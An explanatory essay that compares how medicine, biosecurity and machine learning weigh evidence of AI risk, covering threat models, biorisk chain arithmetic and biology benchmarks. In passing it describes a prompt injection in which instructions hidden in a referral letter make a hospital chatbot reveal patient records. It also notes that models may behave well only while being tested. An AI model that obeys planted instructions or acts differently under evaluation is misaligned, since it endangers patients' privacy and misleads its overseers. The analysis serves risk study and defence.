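# How Medicine, Biology and Machine Learning Judge Evidence of AI Risk

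## The three communities and how each decides what to believe

Evidence of AI risk is whatever researchers use to judge whether an artificial intelligence system could cause serious harm. It includes arguments about how the harm would come about, test scores, staged attacks, trials with volunteers, records of past failures, and expert forecasts. Much of it comes from three research communities. Clinical medicine studies the care of patients. The life sciences study living things, and one of their specialisms, biosecurity, works to stop people from using biology to do harm. Machine learning researchers build the AI systems themselves, which learn patterns from data, unlike older software that followed rules written by a programmer. Some of these researchers specialise in security or safety. Members of all three communities may examine the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is dangerous,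 often because they have different ideas of what would show that it is.

### Epistemic norms and epistemic cultures

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes an epistemic norm as a concrete rule for when researchers should accept, share or challenge a claim. One such rule is that other people must be able to repeat a finding. Another is that researchers must preregister their studies, which means publishing their questions and analysis plan before they know the results.

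Norms depend on their surroundings. A demand for repeated experiments means little in a field where no journal publishes them and no funder pays for them. In *Epistemic Cultures*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina (1999) studied particle physicists and molecular biologists at work. She used the term "epistemic culture" for the habits, instruments and working relationships through which a field makes its knowledge. She argues that affinity, necessity and historical coincidence all shape such a culture, so two experimental sciences can work in very different ways.

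*The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, Knorr Cetina's essay on the same two fields, reports that the physicists, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, hardly ever dealt with the particles that interested them. During one upgrade of two large experiments, they took data in four runs of about four months each between 1987 and 1990, and they spent most of their effort designing, building and understanding their own detectors. They considered a measurement nearly meaningless until they had combined it with theory and simulation. The molecular biologists handled cells, DNA and animals every day. When a reaction failed, they tried several variations and kept whichever worked, rather than stopping to find out why, as the physicists would have.

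Physicists and biologists also treated disagreement differently. In early 1991 the physicists had about 45 rival sets of figures for how matter is distributed inside a proton, and no way to tell which was right. They ran their calculations with as many sets as they could and used the spread between the answers as a measure of their uncertainty. Biologists with rival theories argue and form camps. Neither group could simply borrow the other's method. If a biologist's engineered virus makes the wrong protein, for example, no calculation can correct the error, and someone has to build the virus again. Knorr Cetina did not study medicine or machine learning in this work. The part of her argument that applies to them is that a field's standards of proof depend partly on what researchers can do with the material they study.

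### Clinical medicine

Medical researchers publish mainly in journals, such as *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose editors send each paper to outside experts before deciding whether to publish it. This review commonly takes several months, and a large study may itself take years. An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve a study on patients before it begins, and leading journals also expect researchers to enter a trial in a public register before they enrol the first patient. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency can keep a product off the market. The FDA also regulates software sold for diagnosis or treatment, but this usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, even though people ask them about symptoms such as chest pain.

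Medicine is unusual in having written down which evidence outranks which. Iddagoda (2026), in *Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine*, sets out the usual five levels, here from the bottom up:

- Level V: expert opinion, narrative reviews and laboratory research
- Level IV: case reports and case series, which describe single patients or small groups
- Level III: studies that compare groups without assigning people to them by chance
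- Level II: randomised controlled trials
- Level I: systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) randomly assigns people to receive or not receive something, such as a drug, and compares the outcomes. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might give it to the healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, which statisticians know how to allow for. Iddagoda notes that most clinical studies set a significance level of 0.05 and aim for a power of 80% or 90%. This means the researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and recruit enough people to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expect.

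Wieten (2018), in *Expertise in evidence-based medicine*, traces the ranking to a 1992 article that launched the movement for evidence-based medicine. Many of the founders were reacting against medical school teachers who had handed down the "best" treatments on their own authority, sometimes with dire results for patients. The article demoted intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from mechanism, in which a doctor infers that a drug should work from what science knows about the body. A later system, GRADE, loosened the ranking. Trials start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one, but assessors then consider how well the researchers carried out each study, so a very good observational study can finish above a poor trial. GRADE still classes experts' reports of their own experience as very low-quality evidence, but it does call for judgement in interpreting the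 rest.

Medicine has reason to rank trials above an understanding of how a drug works, because it often lacks that understanding. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that drug knowledge is largely a matter of observed associations, with little theory behind them and mechanisms that nobody fully understands, and that trials let doctors manage the risk anyway. Machine learning models have the same three features, so London proposed judging them in a similar way. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) take up this comparison but caution that the shared features don't strictly imply that trials will work for AI. They think the comparison suggests a research strategy that may or may not succeed, and they see that strategy in the many calls for RCTs of medical AI.

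The ranking is poorly suited to some questions about AI. It developed around the question of whether a treatment works, and even Iddagoda recommends case reports, from the second-lowest level, for discovering rare or unexpected harms. Some harms can't be studied in a trial at all. For example, no ethics committee would let volunteers try to make a real pathogen with a chatbot's help. In such cases, a clinician who follows the ranking has only evidence from its lowest levels.

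### The life sciences and biosecurity

Biologists publish in journals too, such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and review can take many months when reviewers ask for new experiments. Many biologists now also post preprints, which are papers made public before review. The research itself is slow. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, observes that in a science like biology a result worth publishing can take an entire six-year doctorate. The approvals biologists need depend on what their research involves. Biosafety committees review work with engineered DNA or dangerous organisms, separate committees review work with animals, and ethics boards review work with human participants. No single regulator covers the field, though in the United States a federal programme controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

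Biologists most trust laboratory research, which medicine ranks lowest, and they want to see a technique work at the bench. They also know how much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The molecular biologists whom Knorr Cetina observed preferred to travel to a laboratory where a technique was working rather than learn it from a written protocol, and they warned one another against interpreting experiments at which they had not been present. This matters for AI risk because a chatbot supplies mostly text, and a biologist from such a laboratory has reason to doubt that a correct written answer would get a novice to a working result. However, the observations are decades old and don't show how far a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment makes up for the lack of a teacher.

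Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results could also be used to do harm, such as a study of what makes a virus spread. Biology has special rules for it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model could answer every question on a virology exam and still give no uplift to someone who already has the textbook and a search engine.

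### Machine learning and its two specialisms

The leading venues in machine learning are large annual conferences. NeurIPS (2025) reported that the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest, received 21,575 submissions, accepted 5,290 and had 21,921 technical reviewers. For the International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions, 5,355 acceptances and about 18,000 reviewers, who wrote some 76,000 reviews. The field also has journals, but NeurIPS (2026) included only 88 journal papers in its programme, compared with thousands of papers in the main track.

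Conference review follows a fixed schedule. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the paper deadline for 6 May and the decision date for 24 September, about twenty weeks later. Few people wait that long to read the work, since authors may post a preprint under their own names during review.

Very little of this research needs approval beforehand. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors whose work involves human participants to follow their institution's approval process, or an informal one, such as review by colleagues, if the institution has none. An experiment on a model alone usually needs no approval, even if it aims to get the model to explain how to build a weapon. After submission, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems, and ethics reviewers then comment on it. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so only in extreme cases. No regulator oversees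 the whole field as the FDA oversees drug research. The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, and the US standards agency, NIST, publishes a voluntary framework for managing risk.

Machine learning's shared standard of evidence is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. A famous example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Because everyone runs the same test, researchers anywhere can compare a new model with last year's. Navaie credits shared benchmarks, along with the release of code and data, with giving the field a baseline of credibility. But a benchmark score is normally an average, and researchers in both of the field's risk specialisms care about exceptions.

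Security researchers deliberately look for the exception. They start with a threat model, which states who might attack a system, by what steps and with what means, and then try to break the system within those terms. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, recount that papers describing a successful attack were once controversial at security conferences but are now common, provided they add some insight beyond the attack itself, such as a way to fix the flaw. One working attack shows that a flaw exists, but not how often anyone will exploit it.

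AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from AI, including harm from systems that escape human control. Navaie points out that in most of AI a success rate of 99.9% would be excellent, whereas a safety researcher wants to know about the other 0.1%. A further difficulty is that a capable model may behave well because it is being tested. Much of the field has developed outside universities, in companies and non-profit organisations, and its members often publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an internet forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too long for work on the newest models. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies Knorr Cetina's idea to this group, and lists forecasting, prize competitions, career advice and web forums, as well as research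 papers, as ways its members develop and spread ideas.

### "This chatbot is dangerous"

Suppose someone makes this claim about a new chatbot that will discuss both drug doses and viruses. A clinician is likely to ask first who has come to harm, and whether those patients would have done better with the care they would otherwise have had. A biosecurity specialist asks what a person could now do at a laboratory bench that they could not do before. A machine learning researcher asks which benchmark the claim rests on and how other models score on it. A security researcher would naturally ask to see the attack. A safety researcher asks about the worst thing the chatbot could do, and whether the tests so far would have revealed it.

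These are types, and real people ask more than one question. There is some evidence for the contrast between clinicians and developers. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about AI tools that support medical decisions. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to act on a tool's output in their daily routine, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The sample was small, the team recruited through its own contacts and LinkedIn, and 18 of the 26 clinicians it invited declined, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the difference than as a measure of it.

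Developers of diagnostic models often report the "area under the curve", which summarises how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it across every possible cut-off. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial in a medical informatics journal, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object that physicians never treat all cut-offs as equal, because a missed cancer and a false alarm have different consequences. They also want external validation, which usually means any test on data from places or times other than those the model was built on. They apply a stricter standard, requiring data collected independently under different conditions, because later data from a similar group of patients is a poor guide to how the model will do in other hospitals. Until someone has run such a test, they would treat the developers' figure as an upper bound on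 the model's performance in a hospital.

### Where the lines blur

That editorial also shows that the same people often work in both medicine and machine learning. Its four authors come from departments ranging from informatics and electronics to biomedical science. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews all had experience of AI in health care. NeurIPS invites papers on health and biotechnology. Its organisers also test their reviewing process with randomised controlled experiments, which an institutional review board approves in advance.

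Methods also spread between fields. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning across the sciences, found that since 2015 deep learning, the technique behind modern chatbots, has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains it covered. Medicine still relies heavily on logistic regression, an older statistical method that shows how much each factor, such as age or smoking, changes the odds of an outcome. A doctor can inspect those factors one by one, but cannot do this with a deep learning model.

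Members of each community also disagree among themselves. Within evidence-based medicine, Wieten finds three models of what expertise is for, and no agreement on whether the later ones replace the earliest. The divide is deeper in machine learning. A researcher who improves average scores on image recognition may submit to the same conference as one who looks for a single catastrophic failure. But the second researcher has more in common with a biosecurity officer, who considers even one release of a pathogen unacceptable.

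## Threat models: arguments about how harm would happen

A threat model is an argument about how harm would happen, rather than a measurement. Researchers usually settle on one before they test anything, because they have to decide what to look for. A team worried about thieves, for example, will test a hospital's software differently from a team worried about tired nurses. Machine learning security, biosecurity and medicine each have their own way of building threat models.

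### An attacker, a chain of steps, a device in use

Security researchers in machine learning begin with an attacker. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ask their field to define precisely the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. For an email filter, the goal might be to get a fraudulent message through. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, in which the attacker can see the model's internal workings, to "black-box" access, in which they can only send it inputs and perhaps see the outputs. Capabilities are what the attacker can change, and strategy is the plan for doing it. The researcher then looks for the worst result such an attacker could achieve, usually without considering how many such attackers exist or whether any of them would make the attempt.

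Biosecurity specialists want to know whether a particular kind of person could get from an intention to the release of a biological agent. Their usual tool is the biorisk chain, which Sandberg and Nelson modelled in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). An actor forms a malicious or misguided intention, develops it into a biological idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a live agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. Other authors divide the chain differently, into five to seven steps.

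The choice of actor matters as much as the steps. Batalis, in *AI and Biorisk*, a guide to the tools of autumn 2023, points out that a novice is more likely to attempt a known pathogen than a new one, and that an experienced scientist doesn't need a chatbot for either. The scientist might gain more from a biological design tool, a model trained on biological data that helps to design proteins and other molecules. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, likewise argues that language models may make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools increase the maximum harm a skilled group could do.

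Medical risk managers usually ask what could go wrong when people use a product as its maker intended, without assuming an attacker. The international standard for this is ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which covers software that counts as a medical device. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. Manufacturers must set their own objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, since the standard doesn't specify a level.

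Device makers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Such misuse may be deliberate, and the risk management process also covers data security. ISO's *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO 14971* (2020) lists security vulnerabilities among the hazards to look for, so the medical approach accounts for attackers to some extent, although it does not start with them.

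### One hospital chatbot, examined three ways

Suppose a hospital offers patients and staff a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines and can read patient records.

A security researcher might imagine an attacker who wants another person's records, knows nothing about the model's internals, and can only type messages or send documents to the hospital. Within those limits, the researcher finds that instructions hidden in a referral letter make the chatbot reveal a record when a nurse asks for a summary. The researcher could easily miss the patient who asks an honest question and gets the wrong dose, because there is no attacker in that case.

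A biosecurity specialist might pick a disgruntled technician with some laboratory training and ask whether the chatbot would give that person any uplift at each step toward releasing a pathogen. The specialist might find that the chatbot is good at explaining why virology experiments fail. The hospital would probably never have looked for this, because the victims would not be its patients. But the specialist's analysis would leave out stolen records and wrong doses, which are not steps toward releasing a pathogen. If it considered only harm that begins with malice, it would miss some biological accidents too. Batalis notes that a chatbot can also cause harm by leaving the safety precautions out of a laboratory protocol.

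A clinical risk manager starts with a patient at home who asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. A wrong answer is the hazard, and it becomes dangerous because no pharmacist is there to catch it. The manager estimates how often this would happen and how severe the harm could be, then does the same for foreseeable misuse, such as a parent asking about a child when the hospital intended the chatbot for adults. A thorough manager would also find the hidden instructions in the letter. The manager is less likely to consider the technician, since few hospitals would call building a pathogen readily predictable behaviour.

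### The arithmetic of a chain

The biorisk chain lends itself to calculation. If an attack needs *k* steps, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of succeeding at each one after succeeding at all those before it, the chance of completing the chain is

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

The numbers below are invented. They compare an actor working without AI with the same actor using a chatbot that helps only with making the agent.

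| Step | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obtaining materials | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making the agent | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Preparing it for use | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Release | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Whole chain | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) |

Because one step has become five times more likely to succeed, so has the whole attack, whatever the probabilities of the other steps. But a step that already succeeds often can't improve by as much. Planning already succeeds half the time in this example, so even a perfect planning assistant could only double the overall risk. This is why biosecurity specialists care so much about whether a chatbot helps with laboratory work or only with reading.

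The fivefold rise also depends on some assumptions, including that changing the probability of one step leaves the others unchanged. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the multiplication is exact even if the steps are related, as long as each probability is conditional on success so far. But a change in one probability can still change the others. Suppose the people who could make the agent unaided are skilled and have a 0.1 chance of preparing it for use, while those who manage only with the chatbot's help have a 0.02 chance. The overall risk then rises 1.8-fold instead of fivefold. If the chatbot helps with both steps, the risk rises more than fivefold.

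The calculation also assumes that the same actors make the same number of attempts. If twice as many people try because of the chatbot's reputation, the expected number of successful attacks goes up tenfold. Batalis and Sandbrink both worry that a chatbot could draw in new people merely by making the task look feasible.

Sandberg and Nelson's model assumes a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When the chain of steps is long, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. In a simplified example, 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance of passing each step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance. Over four steps, the strong actors produce about 6.6 successes and the weak produce 1. Over two steps, the strong produce about 8 and the weak produce 100.

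Finally, there must be no substitute route. Anterola and colleagues argue that an actor could obtain materials, or release an agent, in more than one way. The chance of passing such a step is one minus the chance that every route fails. If there are two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing the step is 19%. If a chatbot raises one route's chance to 50%, the chance of passing the step rises to 55%, a little under three times as high. An analyst who overlooks the second route will see a fivefold increase from 10%, and will therefore exaggerate what the chatbot adds and underestimate the danger that was already there.

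### From a test result to deaths per year

Righetti (2025) attempted the calculation with real estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report covers a single scenario, in which a lone individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplied six quantities: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, how many would get past the remaining obstacles, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

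Righetti then supposed that a future AI system passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it would enable an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise influenza. It would also help produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. He estimated that, with no new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

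In his model, the number of people able to carry out the work rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows much less steeply because most of the newcomers come from groups he thought less likely to try. The model replaces the constant in the "same actors" assumption with his best guess at how likely each group is to try.

The result depends heavily on those guesses. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% after it, so the two ranges overlap. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the report and gave similar middle estimates, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they had seen his model, and none of them had data on past attacks of this kind to check it against. The report is most useful for showing which guess affects the answer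 most. A reader who thinks that almost nobody would attempt an attack can change that number and see how the estimate changes.

### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of an AI system is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In the invented chain above, it is 1 in 1,000 minus 1 in 5,000, or 4 in 5,000. The figure depends heavily on which tools count as existing. OpenAI's safety policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. A company could instead compare each new model with the best one already on sale. If ten models in a row each raised the risk by 10% over the last, none would look alarming by that measure, but the risk would have risen to about 2.6 times its original level.

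### "The Reality of AI and Biorisk"

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined two threat models in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the best-known sceptical review of this subject. In one, a language model helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the other, specialised biological tools help someone create a new toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. For each, they asked whether the theory was sound and whether anyone had tested it properly.

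They concluded that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk from information and planning compared with the internet. The few uplift studies that included such a comparison had found no statistically significant difference. They added that information is only an early step, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access. Righetti's baseline has the same number of capable biology PhDs (20% of 150,000), but he also counts 1% of 20 million science and engineering graduates. That adds 200,000 people, far more than the PhDs, before allowing for other obstacles.

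Peppin and colleagues found no known case of anyone misusing biological tools, and many signs that the tools were immature. For example, protein structures predicted by AlphaFold worked less well than experimentally determined ones when researchers used them to search for drugs. Peppin and colleagues expected progress to be slow and uneven because training data was expensive and often proprietary.

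They mainly recommended whole-chain analysis, in which researchers study how AI affects every stage from idea to release, including access to materials and laboratories, and stop relying on tests of what a model knows about biology. They described the risk as a future one rather than an immediate threat, but said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

Most of the 13 authors came from AI companies, university AI research and AI policy rather than biology. They included staff of Cohere and Mistral, which sell language models, and of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy. Their reading of the studies may still be right, and a biosecurity specialist would also ask about every stage of the chain. They complained that AI safety papers and the established literature on managing biological risk seldom cite each other.

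### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 conclusion about the evidence is now out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make such weapons, and applied its stricter category as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 later that year, though it said it had no definitive evidence. By July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) stated that language models offer "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process", which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 conclusion.

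Anterola and colleagues collect more specific evidence, though none of it demonstrates a complete attack. The Virtual Lab, a system of AI agents, designed 92 antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus that researchers then validated in the laboratory, so biological tools are less brittle than they looked. Other systems monitor a scientist's work through smart glasses and assist in real time. Brent and McKelvey reported in 2025 that current models could guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which challenges the idea that novices would fail for lack of tacit knowledge.

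The request for whole-chain analysis remains more relevant, because hardly anyone has met it. Anterola and colleagues find that AI helps a lot with planning and increasingly with design, but that its measured help across the whole chain is still low and uncertain. They could not find a biological test that covers the whole chain, that several organisations accept and on which the best models haven't already reached the top score. Anthropic's trials with people come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them.

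Tracing a particular tool through the chain is easier. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) does this for a protein design model whose smallest version anyone can download. It judges that the model could plausibly ease four of seven steps, and argues against Peppin and colleagues that a tool can raise the risk without affecting the entire chain. That is correct arithmetically, because making some steps easier raises the chance of completing them all, but Peppin and colleagues had made the weaker demand that the whole chain be studied. Qureshi and colleagues also say that their judgements about the four steps are subjective.

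### The case against waiting

It may be impossible to get evidence for every link in the chain in time. Analysts of computer crime can compare their models with breach reports and databases of known flaws. But Anterola and colleagues note that there have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so nobody can check an estimate against outcomes. Although experts can refine their guesses, a government that insists on proof for every link might not get it until an attack has happened.

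In 2023, Sandbrink argued for acting early, though he still called most of these risks speculative. Because AI could improve quickly and unpredictably, he thought it prudent to prepare safeguards while others gathered the evidence. He also noted that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can strip out its safeguards and pass on the altered copy. A company can later relax an unnecessary restriction on its own chatbot, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. If caution is ever justified ahead of the evidence, I think it is in decisions to publish weights.

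Caution still needs a believable threat model, or it would justify restricting almost anything. Biologists have complained for years about caution without one. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, published in 2011, objected that biosecurity discussions dwell on the consequences of sophisticated research falling into the wrong hands and neglect how likely that is. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that technical barriers to biological attack seem low, yet such attacks almost never happen, and there is no good explanation. If a taboo or a preference for guns and bombs holds people back, making the biology easier may increase attacks less than a threat model based on technical barriers would suggest, though nobody knows whether that restraint would last.

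Some biosecurity specialists also think the field's threat models are too narrow. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI companies and their advisers concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, so a test built around viruses is a poor guide to chemical risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a similar criticism of one company, whose published model of chemical and biological risk covers only one pathway to harm.

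### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Machine learning researchers also disagree about how realistic their threat models are. Much academic work is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. A standard way to find one is to compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Computing them directly requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internal parameters.

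Apruzzese and colleagues, a team of academics and staff from Meta and Norton, looked for criminals who work this way. They found none in a public database of AI incidents. A security company then gave them data on about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found simple, decades-old tricks.

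The team also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the top teams to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Academics commonly measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about how many days it takes. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

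Apruzzese and colleagues also object that academics tend to attack a model on its own, while criminals face a whole system. Peppin and colleagues made a similar complaint about biology. Facebook's spam detector, for instance, had four layers, some of which did not use machine learning, and a spammer had to get past all of them. Researchers also use basic terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper whose "white-box" attacker has the training data and another whose "white-box" attacker does not. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their criticism for software that detects network intruders and whose gradients an outsider can't see.

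The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a victim may have no way to tell how an attacker chose an input. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this. They answer the question in the title by saying they "cannot prove it (yet)", and they don't dispute the individual papers' findings.

Worst-case tests also catch defences that only appear to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that some defences only made gradients hard to use, so the standard attack failed but the weakness remained. The researchers got around seven of nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations by designing new attacks, so a survey of current criminals could not have exposed those seven. They argued that a defence has to withstand attacks not yet invented as well as those already in use.

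White-box access is also more plausible when developers publish their models' weights. If the hospital builds its chatbot on a model that anyone can download, an attacker can compute gradients on a private copy and test attacks for weeks before sending the chatbot a message.

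## Benchmark scores: what a test result shows about danger

Once researchers have a threat model, the easiest way to check part of it is usually a benchmark. For example, a biosecurity specialist who worries that a hospital chatbot could help a disgruntled technician can ask the chatbot a few hundred questions about failed virology experiments and count the right answers. Biologists, doctors and machine learning researchers have different doubts about what that count means for danger.

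### How a risk benchmark works

The builders of a risk benchmark pick a step at which they think an attacker would get stuck, and ask specialists to write questions about it. Other specialists check the answers. The builders then give the questions to human experts, whose scores serve as a baseline for a model's score. They rarely ask about weapons directly, because such questions would be hazardous to publish. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used multiple-choice test, is called a proxy because it covers knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, or that someone would need before learning it.

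Machine learning researchers trust benchmarks largely because they are easy to repeat. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks ten times each, for a total of 2,160 runs. Nobody could repeat tests that often with human volunteers. The repeats show how much a score varies by chance. The models were released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the best score on text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period.

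AI companies depend on benchmarks too. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can look at sample questions from a published benchmark, but companies described most of their other evaluations so briefly that Ho and Berg could do little more than trust the results.

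### The Virology Capabilities Test

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the common biological benchmarks. It comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the team wanted to test troubleshooting, which ordinary exam questions miss. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

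SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and the team threw out any that a non-expert could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team also excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

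Virologists with internet access set the human baseline, averaging 22.1% on questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, so models had passed that mark about a year before anyone knew.

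Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives newer scores. The company compared its model Beam with 12 other models with downloadable weights, and ran every test three times.

| Benchmark | Subject | Human reference score | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
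| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 version, text only | Virology troubleshooting | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

The virology figure isn't directly comparable with o3's. The 2026 version has 279 questions, and Reflection AI used only the 107 that need no image. Its comparison also leaves out models whose owners keep the weights private, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, anyone can now download a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts on these questions.

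### What the expert score means

It may seem odd that specialists get only a fifth of the questions right in their own field. Part of the reason is the marking. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a candidate scores only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is

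P(correct) = *q*ⁿ

If each question has six statements, a candidate who judges 77% of statements correctly gets 21% of the questions right, and one who judges 91% correctly gets 57%. A gap as wide as the one between the experts and GLM-5.2 could therefore come from a difference of about 14 percentage points in accuracy on each statement. This calculation assumes that statements are equally difficult and independent, which real ones are not, but all-or-nothing marking still makes a good candidate look much worse than a very good one.

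Scores also depend on the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models have trained on the writing of the whole field and are surprisingly good at it. Their scores are some evidence that the key is reliable, because models would do as badly as people if it were arbitrary.

Whether a model outperforms experts can also depend on which expert score is used for comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which the company wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of an expert with a PhD at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score.

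The format of the questions can change a score just as much. LAB-Bench, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful biology assistant, with tasks such as reading figures and planning work with DNA sequences. In one part, models must spot errors planted in published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that this task is much evidence about misuse, since an attacker could download the correct protocol. By mid-2025 models had largely mastered the parts of LAB-Bench that companies used. Its successor, *LABBench2* (2026), asks for open answers and often makes the model find or open the relevant file. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model, evidently partly because the older format had made the tasks easier.

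### The dispute over tacit knowledge

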